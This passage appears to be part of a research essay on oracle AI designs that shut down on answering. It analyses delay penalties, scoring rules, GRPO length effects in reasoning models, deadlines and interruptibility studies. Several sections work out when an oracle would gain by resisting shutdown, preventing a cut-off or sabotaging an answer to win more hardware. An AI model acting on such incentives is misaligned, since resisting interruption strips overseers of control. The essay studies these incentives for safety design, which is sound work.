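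For a penalty on delay to work, the score must also have an upper limit. In Edward Gracely's "Devil's Offer" of 1988, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) recounts, a person waits in torment to improve her chances of winning infinite joy. Even when another day would improve her chances by only 0.000007, the expected gain is infinite and the day's torment is finite, so no finite penalty would make her stop. The bridge oracle can never gain more than 1, which is why a penalty of a hundredth of a point an hour has any effect on it.

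### Discounting, and its cost in accuracy

Marginal Revolution suggests that the best way out of the devil's puzzle is a very high discount rate and little aversion to risk. A discount rate makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. If the bridge oracle's reward loses 10% of its value every hour, the oracle maximises a(t) × 0.9^t and does best to answer after about 1.9 hours, when it is right with probability 0.87. If the reward loses half its value every hour, the oracle should guess immediately. The same arithmetic applies to a steady cut-off risk, the chance per unit of time that something halts the system before it answers.

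Designers may also want a high discount rate because it discourages long-term plans. But the same rate affects when the oracle answers, so a rate high enough to discourage a plan can also make the oracle answer sooner and less accurately. The oracle described earlier gives up 0.75 on its first answer so that the engineers double its hardware and each later answer gains 0.125. If the questions come once an hour and never end, this plan stops being worthwhile only when each hour's reward is worth less than 6/7 of the previous hour's. At that rate, an oracle free to choose its time on a single question would answer after about an hour and a half, with an accuracy of 82%. If the plan gained twice as much per later answer, the reward would have to lose a quarter of its value every hour to discourage it, and the oracle would answer after about 46 minutes, with an accuracy of 71%.

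The stronger the incentive to delay, the steeper the discount rate needed to cancel it, and the less work the oracle does on its answer. A steep rate also gives almost no weight to harm that comes late, so it removes the oracle's reasons to prevent a distant disaster along with its reasons to cause one. Confining the goal to one episode and penalizing delay separately seems better, since the two can be set independently.

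### Scores that reward precision

Designers can also change how the score depends on the answer. Instead of saying "yes" or "no", as it has so far, the oracle could report a probability, and the designers could use a proper scoring rule, under which it maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes. These rules differ in how much they reward further work. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who predicts the next toss of a biased coin and can first toss it as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per toss. They define an index that measures how much error remains under each rule when the expert chooses the number of tosses that is best for her, and they find the one rule that does best on this index.

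The shape of the scoring rule affects how long the bridge oracle should compute. Suppose its confidence in its preferred answer after t hours is exactly a(t), and its score is 1 minus twice the squared difference between the probability it reports and the outcome. As before, an even guess earns 0.5 and a certain, correct answer earns 1. But the last gains in confidence now raise the expected score by nearly twice as much as they did under the plain score. With a penalty of 0.05 an hour, the oracle should compute for about 3.7 hours and reach 96% accuracy, compared with 2.8 hours and 93% under the plain score.

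A better scoring rule gets more accuracy for the same reward, which is useful when a system would otherwise do too little work. It doesn't prevent endless delay, because if waiting carries no penalty, the reported probability keeps getting closer to the truth and the expected score keeps rising under any of these rules.

### Avoiding the final state

The oracle might also delay its answer to stay switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that for most goals, in a certain sense of "most", an agent that maximises its average reward avoids being shut down. A terminate-on-output design shuts the oracle down as soon as it answers, so this result might seem to predict that the oracle will put off answering.

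Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, because every action there leads back to it. In their Pac-Man example, the "game over" screen is a terminal state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it, roughly, by the reward an agent could get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that lets the agent choose which of two states to stay in for ever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

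"Most" is defined here over all the ways to shuffle any given assignment of rewards among the states. For any state where the agent could stay forever, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up there. With three such states and three different rewards, for example, each state is the best in only a third of the shuffles. An agent that enters a terminal state can't leave, so under most shuffles it should avoid that state.

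In this model, the bridge oracle has one state called "still computing", where it can stay indefinitely, and two terminal states, "halted after yes" and "halted after no". The designers give a reward of 1 in the terminal state with the right answer and 0 everywhere else, so the optimal policy is to go to that terminal state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what holds under most shuffles, because the designers chose one assignment on purpose. In this small model, halting is also optimal under most shuffles, since the reward of 1 falls on a terminal state in two cases out of three. If the model had a hundred separate computing states where the oracle could stay, staying on would be optimal under most shuffles, but halting with the right answer would still be optimal under the designers' reward.

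When all the reward comes at the final state, the theorem gives no reason to avoid that state. It doesn't explain delay either, because an agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited run gets the same average whether it reaches the right answer after one hour or a thousand. One could model the oracle's rising accuracy by adding a separate terminal state for each hour, with a reward of a(t). The theorem covers only models with finitely many states, so there would be a last hour, and the optimal oracle would wait until then to answer. This delay would come from the accuracy curve, and a penalty for each hour of waiting would shorten it.

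The theorem is more relevant to a shutdown that comes before the answer. If there is a terminal state, "halted without an answer", worth 0, the oracle has an incentive to avoid that state until it has answered. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of the kind they study would generally stop people from deactivating them if they were physically able to. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in fully observable worlds with finitely many states. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments and that designers don't pick rewards at random. The size of the oracle's incentive depends on whether the designers use its unfinished work. If each hour lowers its score by 0.01, an oracle that people switch off after one hour with no answer loses the whole 0.93 it expected to score. If the designers accept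 its best guess at that moment, it loses only about 0.19.

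## How training affects the time a reasoning model takes

The bridge oracle uses a known accuracy curve to work out when to answer. Existing AI systems have no such curve, but *reasoning models* have a similar stopping problem. These are language models that developers have trained to write out working before giving a final answer, and they halt once they have answered. They learn when to stop working through training rather than from a hand-written rule, and in several well-documented cases training made the working much longer.

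### How a reasoning model stops

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question and the text so far, and the program running it picks one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe a run as ending when the model produces a special end token or uses up its token budget.

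A reasoning model writes its working, a marker that ends the working, its answer, and then an end token. The program running the model then stops generating tokens, so the model can't revise what it wrote. This is close to a terminate-on-output design with a deadline, except that the deadline is measured in tokens instead of hours. The similarity is weaker in everyday use, because a user can reply and start the model again.

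A reasoning model has a small probability of ending its reasoning at each of the thousands of tokens it may write. Suppose, for simplicity, that this probability is always 1 in 1,000. The model will then write 1,000 tokens of reasoning on average. If training lowers the probability to 1 in 2,000, the average doubles, so a small change at every token is enough to make the model take twice as long.

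### Training on the final answer alone

The best-known example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For maths questions, a program gave 1 if the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 if it didn't. The program also gave credit for putting the working and the answer inside the right markers, but the score did not depend on the length of the response.

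The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others to the same question. The *advantage* of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

where R_i is its score. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the format scores are all equal, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

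Training can lengthen the working even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers include a check of the arithmetic and 6 of those are right, while only 2 of the 8 answers without a check are right. Half the answers are right overall, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The answers with a check have a total advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, and those without have a total of −4. The update therefore makes checking more common, which adds tokens to the working without the model having to foresee anything.

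The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its average response length also rose steadily, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. After about 8,200 of the 10,400 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and performance jumped.

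The jump looks as if the model uses extra time as soon as it gets some, but the higher limit alone could explain part of it. Answers that the old limit cut off could now run longer, which would raise the average length before the model had learned anything new. Some of those answers would also now reach a conclusion and score.

In other training runs, response lengths settled well below the limit. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that responses converged to about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000 in the Light-R1 project, and to about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000 in DAPO. An ideal oracle with the bridge accuracy curve and no penalty for time would have used the whole allowance. These models may have stopped short because further reasoning no longer improved their answers, or because any improvement no longer affected the training updates.

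This kind of training can also shorten answers or leave their length about the same, depending on how the model reasons beforehand and on what earns a score in the task. *Rank-R1* (2025) reports no noticeable growth in answer length for a model that ranks documents by relevance, and suggests that the task is too simple to need long reasoning and that the model already reasoned sensibly before training. In *Clinical-R1* (2025), a medical model first learned from examples to write long, exhaustive reasoning, which GRPO then shortened sharply.

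### A formula that favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in length comes from the training formula itself. In the version of GRPO that they analyse, the quantity that the update increases is, leaving out a safeguard against large changes,

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t ρ_(i,t) A_i

Here G is the number of answers in the group, |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ_(i,t) is the probability of token t in answer i under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. The factor 1/|o_i| divides an answer's advantage among its tokens, so each token of a long answer gets a smaller share.

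A group of four answers might contain two right answers and two wrong ones, one wrong answer with 200 tokens and the other with 2,000. The mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Wrong answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |
| 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0005 |

The update discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. After many updates, the wrong answers the model still gives tend to be long. Among right answers, the update favors short ones, because it encourages each of their tokens more strongly.

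A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, so rambling would not raise the expected score, and the design in this case gives no incentive for length. The lengthening is a side effect of the update rule. Liu and colleagues derive the update that would follow the expected score exactly, and find that it does not divide by length or by the standard deviation.

Their repaired version, Dr. GRPO, drops both and can divide by a constant instead, such as the token budget. With a budget of 4,000, every token of both wrong answers above would get a weight of −0.5/4,000, or −0.000125, whatever the answer's length. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition maths with each version. Responses grew at first under both, then levelled off under the repaired formula but kept growing under the original even when the score had almost stopped improving. On five sets of test questions,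 the model trained with the repaired version gave much shorter wrong answers, and its accuracy held up.

Other groups have found signs of the same bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that training on right and wrong answers together leads to longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect on 100 school maths questions. Wrong answers averaged 295 tokens under GRPO, against 281 for a reference model, a rise of only 5% in a sample with few wrong answers. Right answers stayed near 212 tokens. By late 2026 the fix was standard enough that *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, listed it among three named variants of GRPO.

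The bias may not explain why R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer. Liu and colleagues say only that it may have contributed, and the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. If DeepSeek's code matched that formula, something else made the reasoning longer. But the code may have differed from the formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't divide by length either, and found that all five did. They speculate that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

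Small choices in the training method can also limit how long responses get. PPO usually subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting from a reference model, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that these penalties add up over a long response and may hold its length down. GRPO applies the penalty differently and avoids this effect. So two developers who use the same questions and scores could end up with models that take different amounts of time to answer.

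### Length penalties

Developers can also change the score. The Kimi Team, which trained another early reasoning model, saw response length grow significantly during training. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) acknowledges that the growth improved performance, but says that very long reasoning is costly and that people often dislike it. The team therefore added a length term, which compares each answer with the shortest and longest answers to the same question:

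λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer gets λ. A wrong answer gets λ if λ is negative, and 0 otherwise. If three right answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Three wrong answers of the same lengths get 0, 0 and −0.5, so the model gets no reward for a quick wrong answer.

Unlike the fixed hourly penalty in the bridge example, this penalty depends on the spread of answer lengths in the group. Saving 10 tokens when the lengths span a range of 20 changes the penalty as much as saving 1,000 when they span 2,000. The pressure to shorten answers therefore doesn't fade just because they have become short.

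The team found that the penalty could slow early learning, so it trained without the penalty at first and added it later. It then made a separate short-answer model, which scored 60.8 on AIME, compared with 77.5 for the long version. The team combined several ways of shortening the reasoning, including a much lower maximum length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

A penalty for length can also end up punishing correct reasoning. *Think Twice* (2026) describes models that got 1 for a right answer no longer than the median right answer in its group, 0.5 for a longer right answer, and 0 for a wrong one. That seems mild, since a long right answer still earns more than a wrong one. But GRPO works with differences from the group's mean. If 12 of 16 answers are right, half of them short, the mean score is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/16, or about 0.56. The long right answers scored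 0.5, which is below the mean, so the update makes them less probable. In general, with p for the fraction of answers that are right, q for the fraction of right answers that are short, and λ now standing for the amount taken off a long right answer, this happens when

1 − λ < p[1 − λ(1 − q)]

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the threshold is p = 2/3. Once the model gets a question right more than two-thirds of the time, training penalizes every right answer that is longer than the median, however sound its reasoning. Replacing any negative advantage of a right answer with zero fixes this.

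Rewarding short answers even when they are wrong causes a different problem. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for all answers with one for right answers only, using a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Limiting the reward to right answers made the model's answers both shorter and more accurate. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, a short wrong answer earned about as much as a long right one, which weakened the pressure to shorten right answers.

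### Length targets

Aggarwal and Welleck took a more direct approach and trained a model to work for as long as its user asks. In Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, each training question ends with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which the researchers drew at random between 100 and 4,000. The score is

1 (if right) or 0 (if wrong) − 0.0003 × |target − actual length|

An answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 in reward. The penalty applies to answers that are too short as well as too long, so a model that finishes early gets more reward by padding its working. A second version, L1-Max, removes that incentive by treating the target as an upper limit and giving a correct answer slightly more reward if it is shorter.

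After 700 training steps, a model of 1.5 billion parameters came within about 3% of the requested length on maths questions, but missed by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained under a similar limit without length targets. L1-Max matched the model trained without targets, often using far fewer tokens than the exact version. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled, so each extra token added less as the working got longer. The bridge oracle's gains also shrink, but along a different curve.

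*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same two rewards at a larger scale, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. This is encouraging for terminate-on-output designs, because designers can train a model to answer within a given amount of reasoning with little loss of accuracy, at least on questions like those in training. The errors on other subjects suggest that designers should still enforce the limit from outside the model.

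### When longer working doesn't help

Rewarding models for longer responses has worked poorly, even though longer reasoning may have made R1-Zero more accurate. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of encouraging longer responses. All of them lengthened responses, and all hurt performance except one that rewarded reasoning actions instead of length. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a length reward made responses substantially longer while accuracy stayed about the same. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that models will exploit length rewards if training goes on long enough, and finds that a penalty for repetition helps.

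Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy even when nobody has rewarded length. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, including simple counting questions with distracting details. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover systems that abandon correct answers when they reason for longer.

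Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, measured how much of a model's reasoning could be cut without changing its answers. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, on 768 multiple-choice questions about logic, reading passages and science. They left the model unchanged and added three parts around it. The first decides whether a question needs any reasoning. The second decides when to check the model's progress while it reasons. The third, a trained reader, uses the unfinished reasoning to give each option a probability.

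The system stops the working when the reader's certainty reaches 0.70 on the scale

certainty = 1 − H / log K

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Certainty is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With three options, and the remainder split evenly, one of them needs about 92%.

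Zheng and Chen ran the same questions with and without early stopping to isolate its effect. Stopping early reduced the mean time by about a third, from 7.524 seconds to 4.960, and the number of right answers from 654 to 652. The system interrupted 369 runs. In 25 of them it accepted a wrong answer, and 23 of those would still have been wrong if the model had continued to its normal end or to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Under the price-of-time rule, the extra time needed for two more right answers would have been worthwhile only if a second of computing was valued at less than about a thousandth of a right answer.

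Most of the later working in the interrupted runs was unnecessary because the answer could already be read. These runs used one small model on multiple-choice questions, with a low limit on its working, so the share of unnecessary working could be very different for a leading model writing a proof. When the model had up to 8,192 tokens and had to write its own final answer, it got only 74.7% right, against 85.5% when the reader took its answer after at most 1,024 tokens of working. Zheng and Chen counted missing or invalid answers as errors, so some of that gap may come from runs that never properly finished.

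### Habit or plan

An oracle that understood its situation might keep computing to get a higher score. R1-Zero's working grew because longer working scored better in training, but this doesn't mean that R1-Zero works longer in order to score better. In the example of the 16 answers, the update made checking more common by adjusting probabilities after the answers were written. The resulting model could check its arithmetic out of habit, without representing anything about scores or time.

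The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in reinforcement learning determines which computations the updates strengthen. A system trained this way might come to pursue reward, but it doesn't have to, and it can perform well without any concept of reward.

Several of the findings above are better explained by habit than by planning. The length bias made wrong answers longer although the extra tokens brought no reward, which would be odd if the model were taking more time to be more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before this training, so reinforcement learning could amplify an existing pattern. They also found that R1-Zero's answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy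 Optimization* (2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, about 10% of a model's outputs were abnormally long because they were repetitive. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished R1 model still overthinks some simple questions.

None of this rules out planning. R1 also uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. A system that weighed the value of more time would do this, but so would one that habitually continued until its working looked complete, because that takes longer on hard problems.

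A better test would change the value of extra time without changing the kind of question. Researchers could give a model familiar problems and tell it, truthfully, that only the answer it reaches in its first 200 tokens will count. Without further training, a model that plans its time should stop soon after that point, while one that works from habit should carry on. But a model may stop only because it has learned to follow instructions about length, as L1 did, so the instruction would have to describe the consequences of working longer and leave the model to conclude that it should stop.

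A system that works for a long time out of habit wastes time on easy questions, but developers can train the habit away with a penalty. If the system were instead trying to get more time, it could switch to other means when a penalty or a limit blocked the usual one.

### Whether training on single episodes gives a single-episode goal

If a reasoning model did plan, halting would remove its incentive to build influence only if its goal didn't extend beyond the current episode, which ends when it answers. In most reinforcement learning of this kind, each update is based on the scores of single episodes. In 2019, Wei Dai and Evan Hubinger, who both write on AI alignment, debated whether that is enough to produce a system that cares only about the current episode.

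The discussion started from an artificial learning rule that another participant had proposed. If the model fails an episode, the rule replaces all its parameters with random ones, and if it succeeds, the rule leaves them alone. Each update depends on only one episode. But after a very long time, the model most likely to be in place is one that keeps succeeding, which it can do by arranging for its future episodes to go well. Like the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, this rule selects for success over many episodes, although nobody specified that as a goal.

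Dai pointed out that gradient descent, the usual way of training language models, works differently. It adjusts the parameters in whatever direction would have improved the score on the current episode, so it should lead away from a model that gives up score now to gain more later. Suppose the bridge oracle is trained with GRPO, and one answer in a group is deliberately wrong and persuades the engineers to buy a faster machine. That answer scores 0 while the others average 0.75, so the update makes it less probable. The faster machine then improves all the answers to the next question equally, which raises the group's mean by the same amount and gives no credit to the answer that caused the improvement.

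Hubinger worried that training can produce long-range goals even when it doesn't encourage them. A system with such goals might be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one whose goals stop at a particular boundary. Dai thought training was unlikely to get stuck on such a system. The system would probably have parameters that set how far ahead it looks, and as long as looking further ahead lowered its current score, each update would reduce them slightly.

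Hubinger disagreed, because reinforcement learning often trains a system to look ahead within an episode. The discount on later rewards applies only between the steps of one episode, and the training objective leaves out whatever happens after the episode ends. If a system's actions in one episode can affect the next, he thought it natural for the system to keep valuing later rewards in the same way across episodes. Dai replied that he meant only an oracle that gives one answer, which a program compares with a label. Such an oracle has no later steps, so training gives it no incentive to look ahead. He accepted, though, that a system could acquire the wrong goal in so many other ways that researchers should try to solve the problem in general.

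Dai's argument seems right wherever a long-range goal lowers the system's score during training. It is weaker when episodes are completely isolated, so that nothing in one can affect the next. A system that cares about later episodes then has no way to influence them, and it earns exactly the same scores as a system that doesn't care. Because the scores are the same, gradient descent neither encourages a long-range goal nor removes one that arose for some other reason.

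Reasoning models are closer to Hubinger's case than to Dai's. Each answer takes thousands of steps and is scored only at the end, so training favours early steps whose benefit comes much later in the same answer. Whether training also makes a model favour steps that benefit later answers is an open question. The incentive to keep working exists either way, because the delay and its reward fall within a single episode.

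## Deadlines, and the incentive to answer too soon

The "timed answers" precaution in the 2012 oracle paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also limits how long an oracle can delay. The designers give the oracle a set time in which to answer or return "undetermined", and then shut it down. The three authors doubted that any time limit would be both short enough to be safe and long enough to be useful.

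How much computing a system can do within a time limit depends on its hardware. On a machine a thousand times faster, a one-hour limit would let the bridge oracle do as much computing as it could in about six weeks on the old machine. Designers can instead limit the number of computing steps, as developers of reasoning models do when they set a token budget, so that faster hardware doesn't allow more computing. But a limit high enough for a hard question still leaves plenty of spare computing on an easy one.

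An accuracy-maximising oracle with a known deadline keeps computing until the deadline. Given 24 hours, the bridge oracle uses all of them, although its chance of error is already below 1 in 2,000 after ten. The deadline only limits how long the oracle can delay. An oracle answers too soon if it stops when more computing would have been worth the wait to the people who asked. A deadline causes this only when combined with something else, such as a score that rewards guesses or uncertainty about when the run will end.

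### Guessing or returning "undetermined"

If time runs out before the oracle is sure, its choice between a guess and "undetermined" depends on how the designers score each. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses w, and "undetermined" earns 0. An oracle with confidence p in its preferred answer expects

p − w(1 − p)

from giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than w/(1 + w).

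With a 30-minute deadline, the bridge oracle's confidence is about 65%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (w) | Confidence needed | Expected score for answering at 30 minutes | Best choice at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.65 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.29 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.41 | "undetermined" |
| 9 | 90% | −2.54 | "undetermined" |

The oracle stops guessing once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.8. Plain accuracy scoring has no penalty, so under it the oracle always guesses, and the engineers can't tell its "yes" from one backed by a day of computing. They could instead ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule. The oracle would then report 0.65, and the engineers could see that it had run out of time.

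A penalty for wrong answers also makes the oracle wait longer when it can choose when to answer. With a penalty of 3, each gain in accuracy is worth four times as much as it would be without the penalty. With a deduction of 0.05 for each hour of waiting, the best time to answer moves from 2.8 hours to 4.8. Designers who raise the penalty to discourage guesses therefore strengthen the incentive to delay, and need a deadline or a larger hourly deduction to limit the delay.

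### Submitting and halting in one step

A terminate-on-output system submits its answer and halts in a single step. Designers can also halt any run that exceeds its time limit and, in training, give it a negative score. They could enforce the limit as real-time control systems do, with a hardware timer that resets the processor if the software has no decision ready by the deadline. Because the timer is a separate circuit, it works even if the program hangs, and a program that would gain by tampering with the clock has little opportunity to do so.

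The penalty for overrunning can make guessing worthwhile again, though. If a run that submits nothing loses n, guessing has a higher expected score than submitting nothing whenever p is greater than (w − n)/(1 + w). With w = 3 and n = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, so the bridge oracle submits a guess with a 65% chance of being right instead of letting the time run out. The designers can prevent this by accepting "undetermined" as a submission that scores 0 and keeping the penalty for runs that submit nothing. At 30 minutes the oracle then returns "undetermined", as it did before they added the penalty.

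An oracle that loses its whole score by being late should also leave a margin. Suppose it has three hours under the plain accuracy score. The last minute of computing adds about 0.0007 to its accuracy, while missing the deadline would lose it 0.94. It should answer a minute early if the chance that the last minute makes it late is more than about 1 in 1,300. With an overrun penalty of 1, that threshold falls to about 1 in 2,700. Either way it gives up only a minute or so of computing, so a known and reliable deadline makes it answer only slightly early.

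### A cut-off that can come at any time

The oracle has much more reason to hurry if it doesn't know when the run will end. An operator might need the machine for something else, or the power might fail. With a constant cut-off risk of h per hour, the chance that the oracle is still running after t hours is e^(−ht). If an interrupted run scores 0, the expected score for answering at time t is

a(t) × e^(−ht)

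Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best time to answer is

t = log₂((h + ln 2) / 2h)

and the oracle's accuracy at that time is ln 2/(h + ln 2).

| Cut-off risk per hour | Best time to answer | Accuracy at that time | Expected score | Most it could gain if the risk vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1 hours | 99% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 hours | 87% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
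| 0.3 | 44 minutes | 70% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.69 | at once | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the risk of a cut-off is 0.1 per hour, a run would last ten hours on average if the oracle never answered, but the oracle answers after two. If the designers had announced a deadline of exactly ten hours, it would have scored above 0.999. With the random cut-off, its expected score is 0.72, the same as with a known deadline of 49 minutes.

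Even partial doubt about the deadline can lead an oracle to answer too soon. If the bridge oracle knows only that the cut-off will come at a random moment between three and five hours in, it does best to answer at three hours. Waiting another hour would add only 0.03 to its accuracy, with a 50% chance of being cut off before it answers and getting nothing.

The same risk also gives the oracle an incentive to prevent the cut-off, as the last column of the table shows. Without a cut-off, the oracle could compute for as long as it liked and its score would approach 1. At a risk of 0.1 an hour, preventing the cut-off would raise its expected score by up to 0.28. If the oracle had a method that was sure to work, it could spend up to 3.3 hours on that method, without working on the bridge, and still expect a higher score than by answering after two hours. An oracle that can't affect the cut-off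 can respond to the risk only by answering sooner, so a quick answer from it is no evidence that it would accept a shutdown if it could resist one.

To discourage a system from rushing its answer or resisting interruption, designers can start by announcing the deadline. They can also change what happens to an interrupted run, because much of the pressure comes from scoring such a run zero.

### Keeping a current best answer

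An *anytime algorithm* gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and the answer tends to be better the longer the algorithm has run. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy analysed such algorithms in planning research in 1988. To work this way, the bridge oracle would keep its current best answer in a register and overwrite it whenever that answer changed. At the cut-off, the designers would take whatever the register held.

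At a cut-off risk of 0.1 an hour, the oracle would then do best to compute until something stopped it, and its expected score would be

1 − 0.5 × h/(h + ln 2)

or about 0.94, compared with 0.72 under the old rule. It would have nothing to gain by answering early. The most it could gain by preventing the cut-off would fall from 0.28 to 0.06. A small incentive remains because a longer run is still a more accurate one.

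All this assumes that the unfinished work already contains a useful answer. This holds for the bridge oracle by construction, since its accuracy rises smoothly from the start, but not for a proof that gives no information until its last line. Experiments are needed to tell whether it holds for reasoning models.

### Interrupting a reasoning model

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They first let a model finish its reasoning on a problem, to measure its length. They then cut that reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

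A *hard interruption* cuts off a model's reasoning and makes the model answer. In the milder version, the researchers inserted only the marker that ends the reasoning. In the stricter version, they also began the answer in the required format, such as the box that holds a final result in mathematics.

Under hard interruptions the models came close to being anytime algorithms, with accuracy generally rising the later the interruption came. Magistral was an exception on some tasks, where it did slightly better when interrupted late than when not interrupted. When Wu and colleagues grouped competition problems by how much working they needed, interruptions had almost no effect on the easiest problems for all three models, but they mattered in the middle of the range. On the hardest problems accuracy was already low, so interruptions could not reduce it much.

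However, the models didn't always stop reasoning when interrupted. On the harder problems, an early hard interruption often led to a longer final answer, sometimes up to ten times as long as the answer given after full reasoning. Wu and colleagues use the term *reasoning leakage* for cases where the model continues its reasoning in the space meant for the answer. The stricter interruption tended to shorten answers in mathematics but made them less accurate. It had little effect in programming, where the models often continued reasoning in the comments of their code. In one program's long series of comments, the model proposes a test for whether a road is critical to a route, finds a counterexample, writes that it is stuck and tries again.

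Because of leakage, limiting the length of the working does not cap total computation. Developers often publish graphs of accuracy against the length of the working, but these understate the computation behind early answers if the answers contain hidden working. For a terminate-on-output design, the deadline has to count every token up to the halt, including those in the answer.

The designers also have to decide which part of a leaking answer is final. In one of the paper's examples, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, has to work out Caroline's age. Forced to answer early, it writes 12, then adds a step-by-step explanation and gives a second answer, 24, which is correct. A design that halted at the first boxed number would have stopped the leak but kept the wrong answer.

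Training or prompting a model to write less doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wu and colleagues also tried Chain of Draft, a prompting method for keeping a model's working short, but Qwen3-8B's programming answers were still more than six times their usual length after a hard interruption at the 30% mark. A separate program that reads an answer from the unfinished working, like the one Zheng and Chen trained, seems a better way to get an early answer without letting the model write more.

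### Asking it to hurry

In a *soft interruption*, the model receives a request to be quick but may keep working. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less in response, while Magistral hardly changed. Requests at the 90% mark sometimes made the total output longer, because the model used more tokens processing the request than it would have needed to finish.

On easy problems, the hurried models were about as accurate as before. On competition mathematics and programming, accuracy fell by up to 30%, largely because of what Wu and colleagues call *panic*. They count a run as panic if, after the request, the model uses less than 1% of its remaining space before it ends its working. They checked 50 runs by hand, and their judgement agreed with this rule in 90% of them. In one summary they attribute more than 90% of the new errors to panic, and elsewhere they attribute up to 80% of the lost performance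 to it.

GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rates of panic among the three main models.

| Point at which the request came | Panic on competition mathematics | Panic on programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the working | 27% | 5% |
| 30% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 19% | 7% |
| 70% | 11% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

In one comparison, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, panicked in 53% of runs and the smaller model in 31%. Qwen3-8B panicked on only about 4% of competition problems at the 30% mark, but this rose to 13% under Chain of Draft. Because the rates vary so much between models, they probably depend a good deal on how developers trained them.

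The paper's example of panic is a lottery problem. Jen picks four numbers out of ten and wins a prize if at least two of them come up. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won something. Before it was interrupted with a request to hurry, GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the possible draws win a prize. Only one of those wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After the interruption, the model ended its reasoning almost at once, wrote out the same counts again, and wrongly simplified the final fraction to 1/105.

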